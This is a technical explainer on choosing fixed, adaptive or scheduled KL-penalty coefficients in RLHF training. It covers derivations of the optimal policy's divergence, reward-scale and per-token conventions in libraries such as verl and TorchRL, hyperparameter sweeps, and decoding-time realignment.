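# Fixed and Adaptive KL Coefficients in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

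## The KL penalty and three ways to set its strength

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three-stage pipeline. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses (supervised fine-tuning). Next, they show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, and use these preferences to train a reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

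The reward model only approximates human judgment, and it was trained on the kind of text the language model wrote before reinforcement learning began. If the language model is pushed hard enough toward high scores, it will eventually produce bad responses that score well. Most RLHF implementations therefore subtract a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Whoever runs the training has to decide how strong to make this penalty.

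### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the same model, usually saved right after supervised fine-tuning.

Each step begins with a new batch of prompts. The policy writes a response to each one, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the reward model scores the finished response. The training code uses the reference policy only to compute how probable each token in the response would have been under the original model. It compares these probabilities with the policy's own, subtracts a penalty from the score, and updates the policy's weights. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran 2 million responses through this loop in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*,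 an early and influential application of the method to pretrained language models. Their style tasks used batches of 1,024 responses, so training took a little under 2,000 batches.

Training over that many batches can lead to overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. The proxy reward is the reward model's score. The true reward normally can't be observed, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so both scores could be measured throughout. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold score rose and then fell.

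### What KL divergence measures

Suppose the policy has written a response of four tokens, with these probabilities under the two models:

| Token | Policy | Reference | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 1.099 |

The logs add up to 1.504 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). This sum is the log ratio for the whole response, and it means the policy is 4.5 times as likely as the reference policy to write exactly these four tokens.

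KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over the policy's own responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y ~ π of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The log ratio can be negative for a single response, but its true average over the policy's responses is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models agree completely. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy now gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log ratios are 0.470 and −0.916, and their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.193 nats. A real model has too many possible responses to compute this sum, so training code estimates the average from the batch. The standard method, given in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to add up the token log-probabilities under each model and subtract the reference's total from the policy's.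 This estimate is noisy and can be negative.

The order of the two models matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Lambert calls the version above the reverse KL and notes that it heavily penalizes a policy that puts substantial probability where the reference policy puts little. The penalty is much smaller for a policy that only stops writing some of the things the reference policy would have written.

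A KL of 10 nats means that a typical response is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The factor is this large because the log ratio is summed over tokens. In a 24-token continuation, the length Ziegler and colleagues used for style tasks, 10 nats averages 0.42 nats per token, or a factor of about 1.5. Over a thousand tokens, it averages 0.01 nats per token, a barely perceptible shift. A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per response or per token, and how long the responses were.

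### The penalized reward and its purposes

Instead of the raw score r(x,y), the policy trains on

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where β is the KL coefficient. If the reward model gives the four-token response a score of 1.2 and β is 0.1, the penalized reward is 1.2 − 0.150 = 1.05. Averaged over responses, the penalty is β times the KL divergence. In token-level code, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score usually arrives at the last token while the penalty applies at every token. Token 4 in the example costs 0.110, and token 3, which the policy finds less likely than the reference does, earns back 0.069.

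β is an exchange rate, in units of reward per nat, so its meaning depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's samples. On that scale a β of 0.1 makes ten nats cost one standard deviation of reward. With a reward model whose scores spread ten times as widely, the same 0.1 would be a much weaker penalty.

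Penalizing divergence from a trained model is older than RLHF on large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) already treated a trained sequence model as a prior to stay close to. But the reasons people usually give for the penalty follow Ziegler and colleagues, who named three. The first is that it works as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping output varied, because minus β times the KL divergence equals β times the policy's entropy plus β times the average log-probability of its responses under the reference policy. The second is that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The third was specific to their style tasks, where they asked people to judge only whether a continuation was, for example, positive and happy, and relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic.

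They also trained a policy on an automatic sentiment score with no KL penalty, and it wrote the same string for different prompts, a run of words ending in "easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the samples more varied but no more coherent. Both policies averaged about +8 on the sentiment score, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. These are a handful of samples from one model, but they show that the entropy term of the KL penalty was not enough without the term that favors text likely under the reference policy.

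That pull protects fluency but little else, so a low divergence from the reference policy doesn't guarantee good output. In another of their runs, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the policy sought the worst-rated content while still writing natural language. The labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that.

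### A price, a distance or a limit

With a fixed coefficient, β stays at its initial value for the whole run. Each nat of divergence subtracts the same amount from the reward, and the policy moves further from the reference model as long as the extra reward exceeds the added penalty. The final divergence can therefore vary between runs. Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. They also reported the main drawback, which is that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, making them hard to compare. A fixed coefficient is nevertheless the common choice today. Lambert, in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes current practice as a small static β or, in many recipes that train reasoning models on verifiable rewards such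 as a correct final answer, no KL term.

With a KL controller, the practitioner sets a target KL divergence instead of β. The training code measures the divergence, raising β when it is above the target and lowering β when it is below. Ziegler and colleagues introduced their controller to make runs comparable, with targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. β therefore varies during training, and its final value isn't known in advance. A controller can also push the policy away from the reference model. If the policy settles at 4 nats and the target is 6, β keeps falling until the policy moves farther away, whether or not the extra divergence is useful. Controllers have become less common but are still used. *Pixelis* (2026), a project on visual reasoning, has a target of 0.15 nats per token and an intended range of 0.10 to 0.20.

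With a hard KL constraint, training looks for the highest reward among policies whose average divergence from the reference is at most some number ε. Divergence within that limit carries no penalty, and no gain in reward justifies exceeding it. If the score keeps climbing with divergence, as learned rewards often do, the policy will move out to ε and end where a controller with the same target would have put it. The two methods differ when the score levels off early, because the constraint lets the policy stay below ε rather than steering it to a target. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which writes the problem in this form, cautions that restricting how far the policy may go limits the damage a flawed reward model can do but does not repair the reward model. This also holds for a fixed coefficient or a KL target.

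### Distance from the reference and distance from the last batch

In papers and training logs, "KL" can refer to either of two quantities, and confusing them can easily lead you to misjudge a setting. The first is the policy's distance from the reference policy, which measures how far it has moved in total since the reference was frozen. The second is its distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses, and this distance resets to zero with each batch.

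The second quantity comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO collects a batch of data and makes several passes of updates over it. With each update, the policy drifts from the one that generated the batch, so the data become less representative of what the current policy would do. PPO usually guards against this by clipping the objective. Once an action's probability has changed by more than, say, 20% in the favored direction, changing it further doesn't increase the objective.

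Schulman and colleagues also tried replacing clipping with a KL penalty whose coefficient adapted toward a target. The term "adaptive KL penalty" causes confusion because in their paper it means a penalty on the size of each update, while in RLHF the penalty is on distance from the reference policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, they tested targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 nats, and the best of these scored 0.74 on a normalized scale, against 0.82 for the best clipping setting. The RLHF targets of 6 and 10 nats are totals over a 24-token response, which works out to 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, still at least eight times the largest per-update target. Copying a target of 0.01 from the PPO paper into a controller that measures distance from the reference policy will produce a model that hardly changes.

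Neither clipping nor the KL penalty replaces the other. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) points out that clipping does not bound cumulative drift. A policy can move a long way over a couple of thousand batches of small steps. Clipping also limits single updates only roughly. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that it checks only the sampled token. A rare token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 triggers clipping although almost no probability has moved, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.80 can pass. The KL penalty limits distance from the reference but does not cap the size of any single update.

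PPO normally trains a value model to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a close relative of PPO, instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures each response's reward relative to the group's mean. Its objective in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains both a clipped ratio to the policy that generated the batch and a β-weighted KL divergence from the reference policy. GRPO puts this KL term directly in the loss, while PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward at each token. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that PPO's approach may discourage long responses because it penalizes the KL divergence summed over tokens.

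Published coefficients can mislead for the same reason. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a GRPO baseline with β = 0.04, but its controlled experiments train from scratch and have no reference model, so the penalty applies to distance from the policy that generated the batch. The DeepSeek-R1 developers did keep a reference policy, but periodically replaced it with the latest policy. Each replacement resets the measured divergence to zero, so the log no longer shows the distance from the original model. Interpreting a coefficient therefore requires checking the code for which model supplies the denominator of the log ratio and when that model last changed.

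Rafailov and colleagues derived Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) from the same objective, reward minus β times KL divergence. They rearranged it into a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using the reference policy but no separate reward model. β remains in the loss as a constant. The policy generates no responses during training, so there are no samples from which to measure how far it has moved from the reference policy.

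## What divergence a given coefficient produces

A β of 0.1 can produce a KL divergence of 50 nats with one kind of reward and 1.4 nats with another. A short derivation gives the divergence of the optimal policy at each β. Training runs usually don't reach that policy, but the derivation still shows how to expect divergence to change with β or the reward.

### The optimal policy at a given β

For one prompt x, the objective is

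J(π) = E over y ~ π of r(x,y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Now define a policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. When we substitute this into the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two policies agree, so π* is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a version of this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

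Suppose that in the earlier example, where two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, one response scores 1 and the other 0. At β = 0.72, the optimal policy is exp(1/0.72) ≈ 4 times as likely to produce the better response as the other. The probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2, as before, and the divergence is 0.193 nats. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so the policy almost always produces the better response.

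To find how the divergence changes with β, let λ = 1/β. The first derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average reward under π*, and the second derivative is the variance of the reward under π*. The divergence of π* from the reference policy equals λ times the average reward, minus log Z. Its derivative with respect to λ is therefore λ Var(r), and because dλ/dβ = −1/β²,

dKL/dβ = −Var(r)/β³

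Here Var(r) is the variance of the reward under π*, which can differ greatly from its variance under the reference policy. The average reward changes with β at the rate −Var(r)/β². Dividing this by the rate at which the divergence changes shows that, at the optimum, the average reward rises by β per additional nat. β is therefore the exchange rate between reward and divergence, and also the multiplier that would enforce a hard limit at that divergence.

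### Normally distributed scores

Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its variance unchanged, so

KL = σ²/(2β²) and reward gain = σ²/β

With σ = 1, β = 0.1 gives a divergence of 50 nats, β = 0.22 gives about 10, and β = 0.29 gives about 6. Halving β doubles the reward gain and quadruples the divergence. Near 10 nats, cutting β by 10% adds a little over 2 nats.

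Eliminating β gives a reward gain of σ√(2 KL), so reward rises with the square root of the divergence. Bai and colleagues found that reward was roughly linear in √KL throughout RLHF training. Korbak and colleagues cite this finding as something their Bayesian account did not yet explain. Normally distributed scores would produce this relationship, although the formula compares optimal policies at different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues followed single runs over time.

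The σ in these formulas is the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt. Differences in average score between prompts don't affect π*, because Z(x) cancels them. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward to a variance of 1 across prompts and responses together. If half of that variance came from differences between prompts, the average variance within a prompt would be 0.5, and β = 0.1 would correspond to 25 nats, not 50. σ² can be estimated by sampling several responses to each prompt, computing the variance for each prompt, and averaging the results.

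The assumption that scores are normally distributed is weakest at small β, because the result then depends on the extreme upper tail. At β = 0.1 and σ = 1, the optimal policy's average score is ten standard deviations above the reference mean. In a normal distribution, about one response in 10²³ scores that high, so nobody can check by sampling whether the distribution is still normal there. The divergence levels off if the reward has a ceiling, because the variance shrinks as the policy approaches it, and can jump if the tail is heavier than normal.

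For example, suppose scores are normal with σ = 1, except that a flaw in the reward model gives one response in 485 million a score of 8. At β = 0.4 the flaw has little effect, and the optimal divergence is 3.7 nats, compared with 3.1 from the formula. At β = 0.25 the formula gives 8 nats, but the optimal divergence is 19.7, and 98% of the optimal policy's responses exploit the flaw. A practitioner extrapolating from runs at β = 0.4 would not foresee this.

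### Rewards of 0 or 1

A verifiable reward often takes only two values, 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Let p be the reference policy's success rate on a prompt. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which gives a success rate of

μ = p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

and a divergence of

KL = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

As β approaches zero, μ approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log(1/p). No policy can be right every time with a smaller divergence. This limit is about 1.4 nats at p = 0.25 and 6.9 nats at p = 0.001.

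| β | KL, normal scores (σ = 1) | Reward gain, normal scores | KL, 0/1 reward (p = 0.25) | Success rate, 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 71% |
| 0.289 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 0.224 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.20 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 1.38 | 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 20 | 1.39 | over 99.99% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 150 nats of divergence in the normal case and less than 0.01 in the binary case. The difference comes from the variance term in the slope formula. The variance of a 0/1 reward is μ(1 − μ), which falls to zero as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, while the variance of normal scores stays at σ² however far the policy moves.

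The β needed for a given success rate depends heavily on p. Dymetman calculates that an optimal policy with 90% success requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A model that already succeeds 90% of the time needs no training, which corresponds to an infinite β. Using the same β for base models of different strength therefore asks for different levels of performance. Dymetman suggests choosing the success rate μ instead, estimating p from a batch of base-model samples, and computing

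β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p)]

Letting β approach zero gives a different result from setting it to zero. For any positive β, the optimal policy keeps the relative probabilities that the reference policy gave to the correct responses, so in the limit it is the reference policy with the incorrect responses removed. When β is exactly zero, every policy that is always correct has the same objective value, including one that always writes the same correct response. If the reference policy gave that response a probability of e⁻³⁰, the divergence is 30 nats, and the objective does not favor the 1.4-nat solution over it.

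Lambert describes evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends toward solutions with low divergence, even without a penalty. This tendency doesn't guarantee that a run will end near log(1/p).

### How far real runs get

Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with PPO to the optimal policy. They used a 124-million-parameter model and an automatic sentiment score, so they knew the reward exactly. To estimate the optimal policy's reward at a given β, they drew many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by exp(r/β). They then plotted reward against KL divergence for this estimate and for the trained policies. After 2 million continuations, the length of their main experiments, the trained policies had significantly lower reward than the optimal policy at the same divergence. Longer training largely closed the gap.

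Practitioners can use the same reweighting to estimate the β-to-KL curve for their own reward model before training, but only at small divergences. With N samples per prompt, the estimated divergence cannot exceed log N, the value reached when one sample carries all the weight. For a thousand samples, this limit is about 6.9 nats, and an estimate close to it indicates only that more samples are needed. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem, because their policies kept earning more reward at larger divergences, where drawing enough samples to estimate the optimum was impractical.

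The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) implies that a policy's shortfall in penalized reward, divided by β, equals its remaining divergence from π*. Some of that shortfall comes from stopping training early. For the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used on Reddit posts, the normal formula with σ = 1 gives the optimal policy a divergence of 556 nats from the reference policy, or 7.4 nats per token in a 75-token summary. A policy with that divergence would write tokens with a typical probability below 0.0007 under the reference policy. No run that still produces fluent summaries comes near that divergence.

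More training doesn't always bring a policy closer to π*, though, and a run can end with more divergence than the optimum as well as less. Dymetman distinguishes two obstacles: the network may be unable to represent π*, and gradient-based training may fail to find it even when the network can. A toy experiment shows both. The model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. When the policy could condition only on the previous token, training put 97% of the probability on three of the correct sequences at β = 0.2 and on a single sequence at β = 0.1. A policy able to represent π* also collapsed at small β when training started from the base model, but it collapsed much less when training started from a solution found at a moderate β.

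The final divergence under a fixed β depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β. For a given reward model and β, π* has only one divergence from the reference policy, so if two runs that share both end at different divergences, at least one has not reached the optimum. The variation between random seeds that Ziegler and colleagues reported is probably a sign of this. A fair comparison of two values of β requires the same learning rate and number of updates.

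At very small β, the penalty has little effect on where a run ends. nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the documentation of a fork of the open-source training library verl, gives a default coefficient of 0.001 for a penalty inside the reward. With normal scores and σ = 1, the optimum would be at 500,000 nats, which no run will approach. With a 0/1 reward and p = 0.25, it would be at 1.39 nats, almost the same as with a coefficient of 0.05. Lambert shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, with β = 0, in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes.

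### Reward scale

Only the ratio r/β appears in π*, so coefficients can be compared across reward models by dividing each β by the standard deviation σ of that model's rewards within a prompt. A β of 0.1 with σ = 3 is equivalent to a β of 0.033 with σ = 1. The formula for normally distributed rewards then gives a divergence of 450 nats, compared with 50 nats for a β of 0.1 with σ = 1.

GRPO can change the reward scale even if the reward model stays the same. In its original form, it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. For a 0/1 reward with success probability p = 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43. If the KL term is in the loss, the division enlarges the reward signal but not the penalty, so a nominal β of 0.05 has the effect of 0.022 on the original reward scale. At p = 0.01 it has the effect of 0.005, so the penalty is weaker on harder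 prompts. If the code instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing the group statistics, the division rescales both and their ratio doesn't change.

By default, verl divides advantages by the standard deviation, but this is optional. *rl hyperparams*, a guide for Thinking Machines' Tinker training service, describes advantages computed by subtracting the mean without this division. It recommends 0.05 as a moderate coefficient and a good starting point, and calls 0.1 or more strong. On prompts with p = 0.25, a GRPO implementation that divides by the standard deviation and keeps the KL term in the loss would need a coefficient of about 0.12 to match the guide's 0.05.

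### Nats per response and nats per token

The derivation above uses the KL divergence summed over the whole response. If the code instead subtracts β times the average KL divergence per token from the response's reward, β has to be larger by a factor of the response length to give the same penalty. A coefficient of 0.1 on the sum is equivalent to 2.4 on the average for 24-token responses and 50 for 500-token responses.

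Targets convert in the opposite direction. The *Pixelis* target of 0.15 nats per token equals 3.6 nats over 24 tokens and 75 nats over 500. A target of 6 nats per response equals 0.012 nats per token at 500 tokens. When response length changes during training, a per-token target and a per-response target stop being equivalent. The optimal divergence for normally distributed scores, σ²/(2β²), does not depend on length, so with the same spread of scores, longer responses have the same total divergence and less per token.

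The blog post *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现* (qlhh, 2025) goes through verl's code and shows that the loss function averages the KL term and the reward-driven term in the same step. Dividing both by the number of tokens leaves their balance unchanged, so multiplying β by the response length would be a mistake when the averaging happens inside the loss.

The logged divergence also depends on the estimator. For each token, verl offers the plain log ratio (k1), half its square (k2), and a less noisy formula, π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 (k3). The four-token response from the first worked example totals 1.50 nats with k1, 1.17 with k2 and 1.00 with k3. Averaged over many samples, k1 and k3 both give the true divergence, but according to comments in the verl code, their gradients do not give the divergence's gradient. With k1 in the loss, the expected gradient on fresh samples is zero, so on average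 the term does not move the policy toward the reference at any β. The k2 gradient is correct, and verl has a setting that reports k3 while training with the k2 gradient.

### What a library compares with its target

Libraries differ in how they compute the KL value that the controller compares with its target. In verl, the controller receives a single number, and its code doesn't specify whether that number is per token or per response. This depends on the training loop, which calculates each token's log ratio from the probabilities saved when the policy generated the batch, then either averages or sums the results. If it averages them, a target of 6 requires tokens to be typically 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The policy won't reach that target, so β will keep falling. If it sums them, a target of 0.15 on 500-token responses allows only 0.0003 nats per token,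 so the policy will hardly move.

TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, has a controller that averages a list of KL values, reverses the sign and divides by the current β. This calculation is correct for penalties already multiplied by −β, but the input is described as the current KL value between the newest policy and the initial one. If a user follows that description and passes in positive divergences, the controller will compute a negative measurement and lower β at every update, however far the policy has moved.

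One batch is enough to identify the convention in verl, OpenRLHF or any other library. The check compares the summed log ratio per response, averaged over the batch, with the value that reaches the controller. If the average is larger by a factor of roughly the mean response length, the target is in nats per token.

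## Choosing a fixed coefficient and watching the run

The formulas for the optimal policy give a first guess at β. Training usually stops short of that optimum, so the final choice requires a sweep, a set of short runs that differ only in β. The developer compares the runs on a quality measure not used in training.

### Setting up the sweep

Normalizing the rewards comes before choosing β, because the effect of a given β depends on the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalize rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, which requires only a multiplier and an offset computed from a sample of scores. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) shows this step in its close reproduction of their OpenAI code.

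Without rescaling, the same β has a different effective strength for each reward model. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes to judge summaries of Reddit posts. On the validation data, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.66 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.36 for the 2.8-billion model and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion model. They adjusted only the mean, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, and used β = 0.05 for all three. If the scores were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the equivalent coefficients would be 0.030, 0.037 and 0.026. With normally distributed scores, this difference alone would make the optimal policy's KL divergence about twice as large for the 6.9-billion model as for the 2.8-billion model.

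The relevant spread for choosing β is that of the scores among responses to the same prompt. If the prompt accounts for most of the score, Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, part of the documentation for its TRL library, suggests subtracting the score of the prompt alone. The scale of the scores should then stay fixed for the whole run. Subtracting a running mean is harmless, and the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) seems to describe something like this alongside a coefficient of 0.04. Dividing by a running standard deviation is riskier, because the effective β then changes with the spread of scores.

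The formula for normal scores can be solved for β to give a starting value of σ/√(2 KL), which is 0.22 when σ = 1 and the divergence is 10 nats. Real runs tend to end below the optimal divergence when β is small, so this value belongs near the top of the range. A reasonable grid is 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, with a run at zero as a control. The values are spaced by ratio because halving β can quadruple the divergence, so equal steps would put most of the runs where the divergence changes little. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), similarly used a log scale for β when plotting human ratings against it.

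All the runs need the same learning rate, prompts, sampling settings and number of updates. Short runs can still mislead because overoptimization takes time to appear. With the β that looks best after 300 updates, the policy's performance may be well past its peak after 2,000. It helps to use the full run's learning-rate schedule and stop early, instead of compressing the schedule, and to train the leading candidates to full length before choosing one.

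### Selecting on held-out quality

Each saved checkpoint gives one point on a plot of quality against KL divergence, both measured on held-out prompts. Human comparisons, a judge model, or a second reward model trained on different data can measure quality. The hypothetical numbers below show how the criteria can disagree at the end of a sweep.

| β | KL (nats) | Reward model score | Penalized reward | Win rate over a fixed baseline |
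|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 66% |
| 0.02 | 28 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 40 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 41% |

Both reward columns are highest at β = 0.01, which has the worst win rate. The raw score favors a small β because a weaker penalty lets the policy raise the score further. The penalized reward has the same bias. For any given policy, lowering β reduces the penalty without changing the score, so the best attainable penalized reward can only rise as β falls. If scores are normally distributed, this best value exceeds the reference policy's average score by σ²/(2β), a gap that doubles each time β halves. Selecting β by either quantity therefore favors the smallest value in the grid.

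Even at a single β, a higher penalized reward can accompany worse output. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats and earned higher penalized rewards. But a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the text had degenerated into long strings of words without spaces. The penalized reward is therefore a poor way to choose β, though checking that it rises is a good test of the optimizer. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's PPO implementation, says it should keep going up if training works as intended.

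In the table, β = 0.05 has the highest win rate, but its lead over 0.1 is within the noise. With 1,000 comparisons per setting, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The sensible choice is 0.1, which reaches nearly the same win rate at half the divergence. When two values tie, the larger β is safer because the evaluation covers only some of the abilities the model could lose. If the best value is at either end of the grid, the grid should be extended in that direction.

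The last step is to repeat the chosen setting with several random seeds. Huang and colleagues used four, and a single run could easily have missed the failures at 1 billion parameters. If a quarter of all seeds fail, four runs will miss the problem about a third of the time. Each seed's final divergence and quality should be recorded separately, since an average can hide one bad run. If the seeds' final KL values differ widely, the remedy is a larger β, a lower learning rate, or a controller that adjusts β to reach a chosen divergence.

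### Choosing by the divergence a coefficient produces

Many practitioners skip the full comparison and adjust β until they consider the KL divergence acceptable. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an OpenAI project, reports that its coefficient was generally chosen ad hoc in this way. Most of its runs used 0.02, after earlier experiments with 0.01 and 0.03.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave the acceptable range a firmer basis by allowing only as much divergence as left the helpfulness score on harmless prompts and the policy's entropy roughly unchanged. They wanted models to keep their safety training when someone later fine-tunes them on another task. They trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, with all rewards scaled between 0 and 1, and tuned β until the divergence was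 near 0.1 nats per token. Holding every method to a similar divergence also made their comparison fairer.

Within that limit, they found that a smaller β was better because more of the safety reward survived later fine-tuning. This is the opposite of the tie-breaking rule above. However, their training objective included an extra term for robustness to future changes, and they attribute the result to a strong penalty leaving too little room to optimize that term. Ordinary RLHF has no such term, so the finding gives little reason to use the whole allowance in that setting. Their figure of 0.1 nats per token is 50 nats over a 500-token response. For mathematics with an automatic answer check, they set β to 0.0001 for all models, in line with earlier work.

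Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402* offers a quicker procedure for its Tinker service. The penalty is off by default, 0.01 counts as light regularization, and users who want a penalty can start at the 0.05 mentioned earlier and adjust it according to the reward curves. Those curves can show that β is too large, because the reward stops improving, but they are much less useful for detecting a β that is too small, at least when the reward comes from a learned model. Tinker adds β × (average KL − the token's own KL) to each token's advantage. This adjustment averages to zero, so the mean advantage doesn't show how large the penalty has become, and KL needs to be plotted separately.

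### Testing other values without retraining

A sweep over six values normally costs six training runs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to approximate the other five from one. In the formula for the optimal policy, dividing β by a number λ raises the factor exp(r/β) to the power λ, so

π*(β/λ) ∝ π_ref × (π*(β)/π_ref)^λ

The reward has dropped out. Anyone with the reference model and one trained model can compute the right-hand side, apart from the normalizing constant.

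In the earlier example with two possible responses, training at β = 0.72 raised the probability of the better one from 0.5 to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Setting λ = 2 squares the ratio, giving odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 0.94. The result is exactly the optimal policy at β = 0.36.

For real text, both models read the response so far and produce logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into token probabilities. The sampler draws the next token from

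softmax[λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits]

This is the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Values of λ above 1 extrapolate to a weaker penalty than the one used in training. The method is approximate because it normalizes the probabilities at each token, while the exact formula normalizes once over all complete responses.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a model trained at β = 0.1. They used six values of λ from 0.5 to 10 to approximate coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate models at those coefficients for comparison. A judge model compared responses to 1,000 prompts. The mixed and retrained models generally agreed well, even in the extrapolated range, and results from both indicated that the penalty at 0.1 was too strong for this task.

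Large values of λ can still break the output. When the task was to rewrite lists of pros and cons as prose, λ = 5 produced incoherent text that copied the arguments word for word. Mixtures can also mislead, because they only amplify preferences that the trained model already has. If a run at β = 0.1 never exposed a flaw in the reward model, the trained model's logits won't reflect that flaw, and a mixture approximating β = 0.01 may look better than a real run would. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixtures to find promising values and then retraining only at those, which also catches this problem.

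Running two models doubles decoding time and memory, which matters little on a validation set but is a serious problem in deployment. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this overhead but loses some performance. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to match the mixed distribution.

### Coefficients that decay

Some recipes start with a strong penalty and weaken it on a preset schedule. Unlike a controller, the schedule does not respond to the measured KL. *Baichuan 2* (2023), the technical report on a family of open Chinese models, describes training the chat models with PPO for 350 iterations while β decayed from 0.2 to 0.005 and the learning rate stayed constant. If the scores were normally distributed with σ = 1, the optimal divergence would rise from 12.5 nats to 20,000. By the end the penalty could have had little influence, and the length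 of the run probably limited the drift instead.

The shape of the decay matters as well as its endpoints. Over 350 iterations, a coefficient that decays linearly from 0.2 to 0.005 stays above 0.02 until about iteration 320. With exponential decay between the same values, it passes 0.02 at about iteration 220, so far more of the run has almost no penalty.

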